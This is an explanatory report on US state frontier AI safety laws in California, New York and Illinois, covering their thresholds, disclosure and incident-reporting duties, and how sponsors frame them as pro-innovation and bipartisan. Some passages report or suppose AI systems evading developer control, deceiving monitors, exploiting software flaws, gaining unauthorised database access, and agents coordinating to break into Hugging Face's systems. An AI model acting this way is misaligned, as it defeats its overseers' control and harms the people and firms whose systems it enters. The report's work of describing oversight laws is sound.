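# Pro-innovation framing and bipartisan coalitions in US state AI safety laws

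## What is a state AI safety law, and how is one made?

A state AI safety law is an act of a US state legislature that regulates the companies building the most capable AI models, to prevent disasters on the scale of a biological attack or a ruinous cyberattack. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted one by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Each law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing extreme risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

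Democrats run all three states. The sponsors nonetheless presented their bills as good for innovation, and several frontier bills won Republican votes. It is unclear whether this framing won those votes. The bills may have passed because they required little of companies, or because the timing was favorable.

### Why the states act

Congress has passed no general law on AI, which leaves room for state laws. A state may regulate business within its borders unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for their inaction, Capitol News Illinois reported.

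Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws but have not yet enacted a statute to do so. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and that December President Trump signed an executive order against the ones he considered burdensome. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state rules on AI model development for three years. As of December 2026 nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

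Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as first making companies publish what they know about the risks, then using that evidence to decide on further rules.

### How many bills, and how many laws

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives the highest recent figure, more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states during the 2026 session. Engine represents startups and objects to the variety of state rules. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, had listed just over 800 by 20 March.

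Far fewer become law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, excluding 28 laws on data centres, compared with 121 at the same date in 2025. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, suspects that federal pressure has reduced the number of states passing AI laws more than the number of laws passed. California had not yet enacted any when he counted. It has since passed several on chatbots and digital replicas, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, so the total for the year will be higher.

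Counts of AI bills introduced in 2025 range from 210 to 1,200 because trackers define an AI bill differently. The highest count is from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which found fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and over 600 in 2024. NCSL keeps a tally of all AI bills, which Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* cites, and a narrower one of bills aimed at private business, which appears in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted bills from a Brookings Institution list through 27 June. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted only bills that could affect companies building or using AI, and excluded bills that mention AI in passing, criminal statutes, and bills on areas such as elections and public education.

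| Source, for 2025 | What it counts | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI-related bills | 1,200 | not given |
| Cato Institute, from NCSL | AI-focused bills | over 1,000 | about 100, in 38 states |
| IAPP, from NCSL | private-sector AI bills | 589 | not given |
| Dawson and colleagues | AI measures, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Gluck and colleagues | bills that could affect AI companies | 210 | about 9% |
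| Brennen | AI laws, without data centres | not given | 159, in 46 states |

Very few of these bills concern the most powerful models. In the sample that Gluck and colleagues sorted by subject, 2.9% dealt with frontier or foundation models and another 5.4% fell under the looser heading of AI safety.

### Three kinds of law

A frontier safety law regulates the developer of a very powerful general-purpose model, regardless of what customers use the model for. It aims to prevent mass casualties or enormous damage. Only Democratic-led states have passed such a law.

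A high-risk AI law regulates systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, mainly to prevent discrimination. It applies to the businesses that use these systems as well as the firms that build them. Colorado passed the best-known example in 2024 and scaled it back in 2026.

Narrow laws deal with one use or product. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, were the most active subject in 2026. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 enacted laws on them. Six of those laws were enacted in states where Democrats hold both legislative chambers and the governorship, and eight in states where Republicans do. Other narrow laws restrict sexual deepfakes, the use of AI by health insurers, or prices that an algorithm adjusts for each customer.

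This report focuses on frontier safety laws and uses the other two kinds for comparison. The three kinds are not perfectly distinct. In 2026, for example, Connecticut adopted only one part of the frontier safety approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. But the distinction matters when someone says that both parties support AI regulation, because most of the agreement between Republican-led and Democratic-led states concerns narrow laws.

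### The basic terms

The frontier laws share a vocabulary. Before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contained almost word for word the definitions in California's statute, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output, and that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind the big chatbots are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a number called the compute threshold. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* compares compute, the number of operations, to the number of bead movements on an abacus. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^26. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total along with the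 original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. Over time, any fixed threshold may cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. Critics raised this weakness against California's earlier bill, SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). As a partial remedy, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. A second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, separates large frontier developers, who have most of the duties, from everyone else.

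Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain sort:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
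- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover harm that accumulates one user at a time, such as bad medical advice across thousands of separate conversations, no matter how many people it affects.

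A safety framework (in the statutes, a "frontier AI framework") is the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits these risks. It covers how the company tests its models, what level of capability it treats as dangerous and what it does when a model reaches that level. The developer chooses those levels, but the state requires it to publish them and keep to them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats safety frameworks as the core of an emerging consensus, since bills in Michigan and Massachusetts use them too.

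### From bill to law

A bill starts with a sponsor, the legislator who introduces it. Outside groups often support the sponsor. The California Legislature (2025) listed three advocacy organisations as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsweek reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project are also backing two much tougher California bills, which legislators introduced on 7 December 2026.

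The bill then goes to a committee, a small group of members who hear witnesses, amend the text and decide whether it moves on. Many bills end there. Lobbying is also easiest to see at this stage. While SB 53 was in committee, analysts for the California State Assembly noted that TechNet, a technology trade group, and others opposed the bill "unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if the text changed as they wanted. The analysts added that some groups might not have updated their positions, because the newest amendments had appeared only the week before.

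If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber holds a floor vote. If it passes, it goes through the same steps in the other chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text, so a bill can stall when their versions differ. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models to an economic development bill. The House version had no such requirement. Negotiators were still talking in early December, and the bill lapses if they don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

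Finally, the governor can sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber in California and New York. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

Instead of vetoing a bill, New York's governor may sign it on condition that legislators later pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first on agreed terms. The state's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, was made this way. After both chambers passed it in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders managed to strengthen her version after an apparent stalemate. She signed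 the original on 19 December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity". The bill to replace the original text with the agreed version followed in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

A legislative majority is often not enough. Newsom and Hochul are Democrats, and both have rejected bills passed by Democratic legislatures. Without the governor's consent, a sponsor needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, which usually requires either near-perfect party discipline or votes from the other party. Minority-party votes also matter when the majority splits or when a rule requires more than a simple majority. In Illinois, for example, a bill that passes after 31 May needs three-fifths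 of each chamber to take effect before the following June.

Companies have no vote, but they can make a bill harder to support, and governors worry about losing investment. The Carnegie Endowment found that legislators in several states turned from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. The opening findings of SB 53 state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which gives these companies less reason to fight a duty they have largely taken on.

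### What "bipartisan" can mean

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the Illinois act, called it "this bipartisan law" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. People use "bipartisan" in at least three ways, to mean that a bill had sponsors from both parties, some votes from the minority party, or votes from a majority of each party.

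In a chamber of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, a bill has sponsors from both parties if one Republican co-sponsors it, even if the other 39 vote against it. If it passes with all the Democrats and five Republicans, it has some votes from the minority party, though seven in eight Republicans opposed it. To win a majority of each party, it needs at least 31 Democrats and 21 Republicans.

Even when bipartisanship is judged by sponsorship, the result depends heavily on which sponsors are counted. Brennen found sponsors from both parties on 31% of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026, but on only 7% when he counted primary sponsors alone. Dawson and colleagues classed three of the 260 measures introduced by mid-2025 as bipartisan.

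To apply the other two meanings, one needs the roll-call vote, which records how each member voted, and the contents of the bill when they voted. The Massachusetts House passed its economic development bill by a clearly bipartisan 148 to 2, but that version contained nothing about frontier AI. "Bipartisan" is also used more loosely when Republican-led and Democratic-led states pass similar laws separately, which can happen without any legislator working with the other party.

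### Timeline

- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state frontier safety law.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, subject to amendment.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment, which brings the act close to California's.
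- July 2026: Governor Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits.
- 7 December 2026: California legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27, which would let the state halt or limit frontier AI development.

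## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois have the same basic design. Any developer that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it at release and report serious incidents to the state. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The laws differ mainly in incident-reporting deadlines, whistleblower protections, registration with the state, and independent audits, which only Illinois requires.

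The table follows the enacted texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's copy of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the final bill from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Large frontier developer | also had revenue above $500 million last calendar year, counting affiliates | same | same |
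| Safety framework (large only) | publish, follow, review yearly | same, but must describe practices "in detail" | same as California, from 2028 |
| Transparency report at release (all) | yes | yes | yes |
| Risk assessments (large only) | summaries in the transparency report; summaries on internal use to the state every three months | same | same; published summaries must be machine-readable |
| Redaction | for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | same | same |
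| Incident report (all) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life (all) | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | none | yes |
| Registration and fee (large only) | none | every two years | yearly |
| Independent audit (large only) | none | none | yearly, from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
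| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Lawyers tend to stress how similar the laws are. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes New York's amendment as aligning the state neatly with California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are in practice a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states as well as everywhere else. That seems right for the safety framework, since one document could satisfy all three states. But a company would still have to deal with several agencies, meet the shortest deadline and pay for the audit that Illinois requires.

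### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model or begun training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, so some duties can apply before training ends.

New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The definitions in California's and Illinois's laws appear to exclude these companies too. A bank that uses another developer's frontier model to answer its customers has no duties under these laws. In California and New York, coverage also depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered either.

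The revenue test combines a company's revenue with that of its affiliates (businesses under common control), so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts as a large developer. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can become a large developer at the start of a new year.

New York further limits its law to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The law exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that this narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges.

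A lower compute threshold could catch smaller but dangerous models, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively harmless ones.

### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic contents include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A developer can put this information in its system card, the technical document that many companies already release with a model.

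A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its safety framework.

The framework itself must cover ten topics. Apart from testing and the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, they include:

- how the company protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
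- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets the state block a release because a model is too dangerous. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

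How much detail a framework needs is unsettled. California and Illinois require a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them. New York's office can also write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail among the design choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports.

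Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

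### What developers must report to the state

Some information goes only to officials. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A state could first learn of a powerful model from these summaries, since the transparency report is due only at release. The summaries are normally due every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it.

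All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report critical safety incidents. The three laws define these identically, as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
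- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt or another part of the definition applied. Ziosi notes that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such episodes would also fall outside the definition, because they neither injure anyone nor involve a model deceiving its developer.

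The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, starting either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spends a week confirming its suspicions could miss the deadline in New York and Illinois before California's 15 days have begun.

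All three states require the developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states require the first incident report to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a brief description. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Officials may therefore learn that something went wrong without being able to establish why.

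The reports are exempt from public records laws. The public will instead see yearly summaries that leave out company names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Developers may eventually be able to avoid some of this duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses that let a company satisfy certain state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, these clauses cover only incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard included comparable independent audits.

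### Whistleblowers and registration

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

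Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report. Directors and officers must see these reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them.

California gives employees more help in court than Illinois does. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees. The whistleblower section in Illinois has neither provision.

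New York's amended act has no whistleblower protection. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls this a missed opportunity, because such protection costs little and can provide early warning.

New York and Illinois have a registration system that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the company's major owners and three contact people but includes nothing about the safety of its models, so registration is very different from a licence.

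### When the duties begin

Published summaries of these laws differ on several dates and deadlines. SB 53 contains no effective date. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. CSIS gives January 2027, which is when the state's own annual reports are due. CSIS also lists a 15-day deadline for incident reports in Illinois, but the final bill sets it at 72 hours.

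Sources differ on when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 6 July. The Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which supports 6 July.

The Illinois requirements take effect in stages. Registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports sets no later date, so it appears to apply from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though they should already have one for California.

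### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and releases it in all three states in March 2028, when every duty is in force. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June, its staff discover that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system during ordinary use, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger, but this is a critical safety incident of the fourth kind.

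If the company and its affiliates had revenue of $600 million in 2027, it is a large developer. Its obligations are as follows:

- **Before release:** It publishes a safety framework that meets all three laws. It registers in New York and Illinois and pays its share of their costs.
- **On release, at the latest:** It publishes a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments.
- **Every three months:** It sends each state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.
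- **By 9 a.m. on Thursday 8 June:** It reports the incident to New York's office, and to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois.
- **By 20 June:** It reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- **Once a year:** It reviews its framework and hires an independent auditor for Illinois.

If the incident had posed an imminent risk to life, the company would also have had to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 6 June.

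If the company's revenue were $200 million instead, the incident deadlines would stay the same. It must still publish the basic transparency report, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois. It would no longer need a safety framework, risk summaries, quarterly reports, registration, an audit or an anonymous reporting channel.

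In all three states, the fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. A smaller company that misses a reporting deadline still breaks the law but does not face those fines.

If the incident had happened in June 2026, the company would have reported it only to California. If it happened in June 2027, the company would report it to all three states, but Illinois would not yet require a framework or an audit.

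### How many developers the laws cover

Very few companies train models this large. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, from two developers: xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4) and OpenAI (GPT-4.5).

The true number is probably higher. All three listed models came out in 2025, and none is from Anthropic or Google. The list omits Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, though CSIS itself describes how that model's ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House in April 2026. Companies often do not disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders can count only the models whose use they can estimate, but a handful of developers is a reasonable guess.

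CSIS treats the revenue threshold as a condition for coverage and expects xAI and OpenAI to meet it because both project revenues in the billions. The statutes instead use the previous year's actual revenue, and a company below the threshold still has the shorter list of duties in the example above.

Better figures should be available in 2027, when New York and Illinois begin registration. Both states must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

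### How the laws compare with other frameworks

CSIS compared the text of nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, measure by measure, as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: the three enacted laws, California's vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the voluntary commitments leading AI companies signed for the 2024 Seoul summit, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators.

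All nine frameworks included four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. All but Anthropic's also included security measures, such as protecting model weights.

The frameworks differ much more in scope. The main contrasts CSIS found are these:

| | Which models | Who has duties | What counts as catastrophic or serious harm |
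|---|---|---|---|
| The three enacted state laws | above 10^26 operations | developers; in Illinois also auditors | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Michigan bill | over $5 million in compute, from a developer that spent over $100 million in a year | developers and outside evaluators | at least 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, plus some fine-tuned models | developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors | mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or grave harm to public safety |
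| EU AI Act and code | from 10^25 operations, or any model the EU's AI Office designates | developers, with light duties for those who fine-tune | also a single death, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or environmental harm |

Because of its lower threshold, the EU's strictest tier would cover roughly six times as many models as the American laws. Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26, in addition to the three above 10^26. The EU's code also includes risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that no American bill in the comparison covers. Its reporting deadlines run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

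The nine frameworks agree on four measures, but this does not amount to nine separate endorsements because the frameworks are not independent. As CSIS explains, many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups helped to shape them, and New York and Massachusetts moved towards California's text once it had passed. The common measures are also the minimum that everyone involved could accept. A company can evidently publish a safety framework and still have weak safety practices. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, in which the best of the companies with published frameworks scored 34%.

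AEI's report examines only the three enacted laws and judges them more favourably than CSIS does. It counts incident reporting among their core elements. CSIS does not include incident reporting in the four measures it found in every framework, because some frameworks other than these three laws omit it or make it optional. AEI considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. CSIS also considers the state laws a good basis for federal legislation, but doubts that they are enough. It notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos from public release, as the company decided to do.

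CSIS also found that the "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, had disappeared from state bills after SB 1047. The idea returned on 18 November 2026, when Governor Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). His plan would also set baseline safety standards, require outside oversight and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. SB 53 contains none of these measures.

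## How do lawmakers present safety rules as good for innovation?

Governor Newsom's office presented the first frontier safety law as good for the AI industry in a release titled *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, but the release never uses the word "catastrophic" and instead refers to "commonsense guardrails" and public trust.

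Some supporters claim only that safety rules do not harm innovation. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom called innovation and growth "fully compatible" with regulation. Others go further and claim that rules speed innovation up. The head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation in Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a collection of endorsements from September 2025.

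Newsom and Wiener cite no study that measured how a frontier safety law affected innovation, and neither do critics such as Engine and Adam Thierer. There has been little to measure, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027.

The framing is older than SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Newsom cited innovation as one reason for vetoing it, then asked a group of academics to advise him. In a passage that GovTech quotes, their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), described a chance for California to provide a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Three months later, Newsom borrowed that language almost word for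 word in his *SB-53 Signing Message* (2025).

### Trust and adoption

One argument is that people avoid technology they fear, so a law that makes developers show how they manage dangers will make the public feel safer and use AI more, and the industry will grow. Governor Newsom of California said in his signing release that SB 53 "builds public trust". In a statement collected by Senator Scott Wiener, Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media argued that for America to win the AI race, Americans need to know that AI is safe.

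It is doubtful that disclosure builds trust, because honest disclosure can bring bad news. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, backed SB 53 because it would produce information that "helps surface signs of threats". That is a good reason to have the law, but news of threats may well make people trust AI less, in which case the fall in trust would be a sign that the law was working.

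Another endorser, the software executive Darius Emrani, cited self-driving cars, saying transparency had made that industry safer. He gave no figures, and a safer industry doesn't necessarily win customers faster.

Public trust in AI may have fallen since SB 53 took effect. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, told Newsweek in December 2026 that it had continued to erode, "perhaps to an all-time low", though this is her impression and not a survey result. The cause she pointed to, a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their limits, has little to do with the law. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to get around security controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trust might have fallen further without SB 53, but a disclosure law can't do much to raise it while such incidents continue.

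### Writing down what companies already do

Wiener presented both of his bills as holding companies to commitments they had already made. In 2024 he said SB 1047 asked large laboratories "to do what they’ve already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk, CIO Dive reported. In 2025 he said SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A company that already tests its models and publishes a safety plan would face little extra cost, and its rivals could no longer save money by skipping the work. Brookings largely agrees and notes that Anthropic endorsed the final version of SB 53, whose requirements mostly matched the company's existing practice.

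The argument that safety rules only codify existing practice fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, which would also have made developers liable for failing to meet a safety standard. In his press release, Senator Scott Wiener stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but he also advertises its "world-first requirements", including a duty to report dangerous deception by an AI system. Those requirements go beyond what the companies had promised, so the argument doesn't fully fit SB 53 either.

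Safety advocates object that existing practice is too low a standard. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply while declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks. On this view, compliance costs companies little because the law requires so little of them. Some press coverage was similarly critical. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

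The law's first year gives the objection some support. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Much of what the public knows about them came from companies' voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a stricter bill and has reason to stress this gap. But if she is right, SB 53 required so little reporting that it put very little burden on leading developers, as Wiener's supporters said it would, and also gave the state very little information.

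### Sparing startups

Sponsors answer fears that safety rules will hurt small companies by pointing to thresholds that limit the rules, or the strictest of them, to large companies. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, Gounardes and Bores, the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act, described their bill as a set of basic protocols for the largest AI companies. Bauer-Kahan's new bill reserves its strongest duties for companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and, in her words, "have the resources to meet them".

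This is accurate about who must comply. Only a handful of companies train models above the compute threshold, and the heavier duties apply only to those that also have large revenues.

The better objection concerns startups that the laws don't cover, many of which build their products on the largest models. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), the startup group Engine argues that if a law makes the developer of such a model responsible for what other people do with it, the developer will restrict access and startups will lose tools they depend on. Engine was referring to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. It expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty too, though less than SB 1047 would have. The objection is weaker against SB 53 because it depends on liability, while SB 53 relies on disclosure.

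Nobody seems to have quantified the indirect costs. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors expect the companies they fund to face higher costs even if the rules place no direct duties on them, while others see good governance as a sign that a startup is maturing.

Thresholds can also change how companies behave. Brookings reports a concern that developers will train models with just under 10^26 operations, or structure their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. This seems unlikely under SB 53, because publishing a safety framework is a much smaller burden than giving up a more capable model. Heavier duties would give developers more reason to stay under the thresholds.

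Newsom objected to size thresholds in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Either he had changed his mind about thresholds or they had not been his main objection to SB 1047.

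### Clear rules or uncertainty

Companies can plan for rules they know, but may postpone investments or pay lawyers to guess when they expect regulation and don't know what it will require. The head of the Omidyar Network was referring to this when he said that SB 53 gives companies "the clarity they need". In his signing message, Newsom added that businesses should not face duplicate or conflicting requirements, and pointed to the clause that lets them satisfy California's incident-reporting duty by meeting a federal standard.

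Some industry leaders now ask for rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, Newsweek reported. He added that industry standards were not enough on their own.

Opponents reply that a state can offer clarity only within its borders, and that fifty sets of rules make a patchwork. They also say that complying is expensive even when the rules are clear. According to Engine, Connecticut's chief innovation officer told legislators in 2025 that a proposed AI law would cost businesses "substantial amounts of time and money" and might drive some out of the state.

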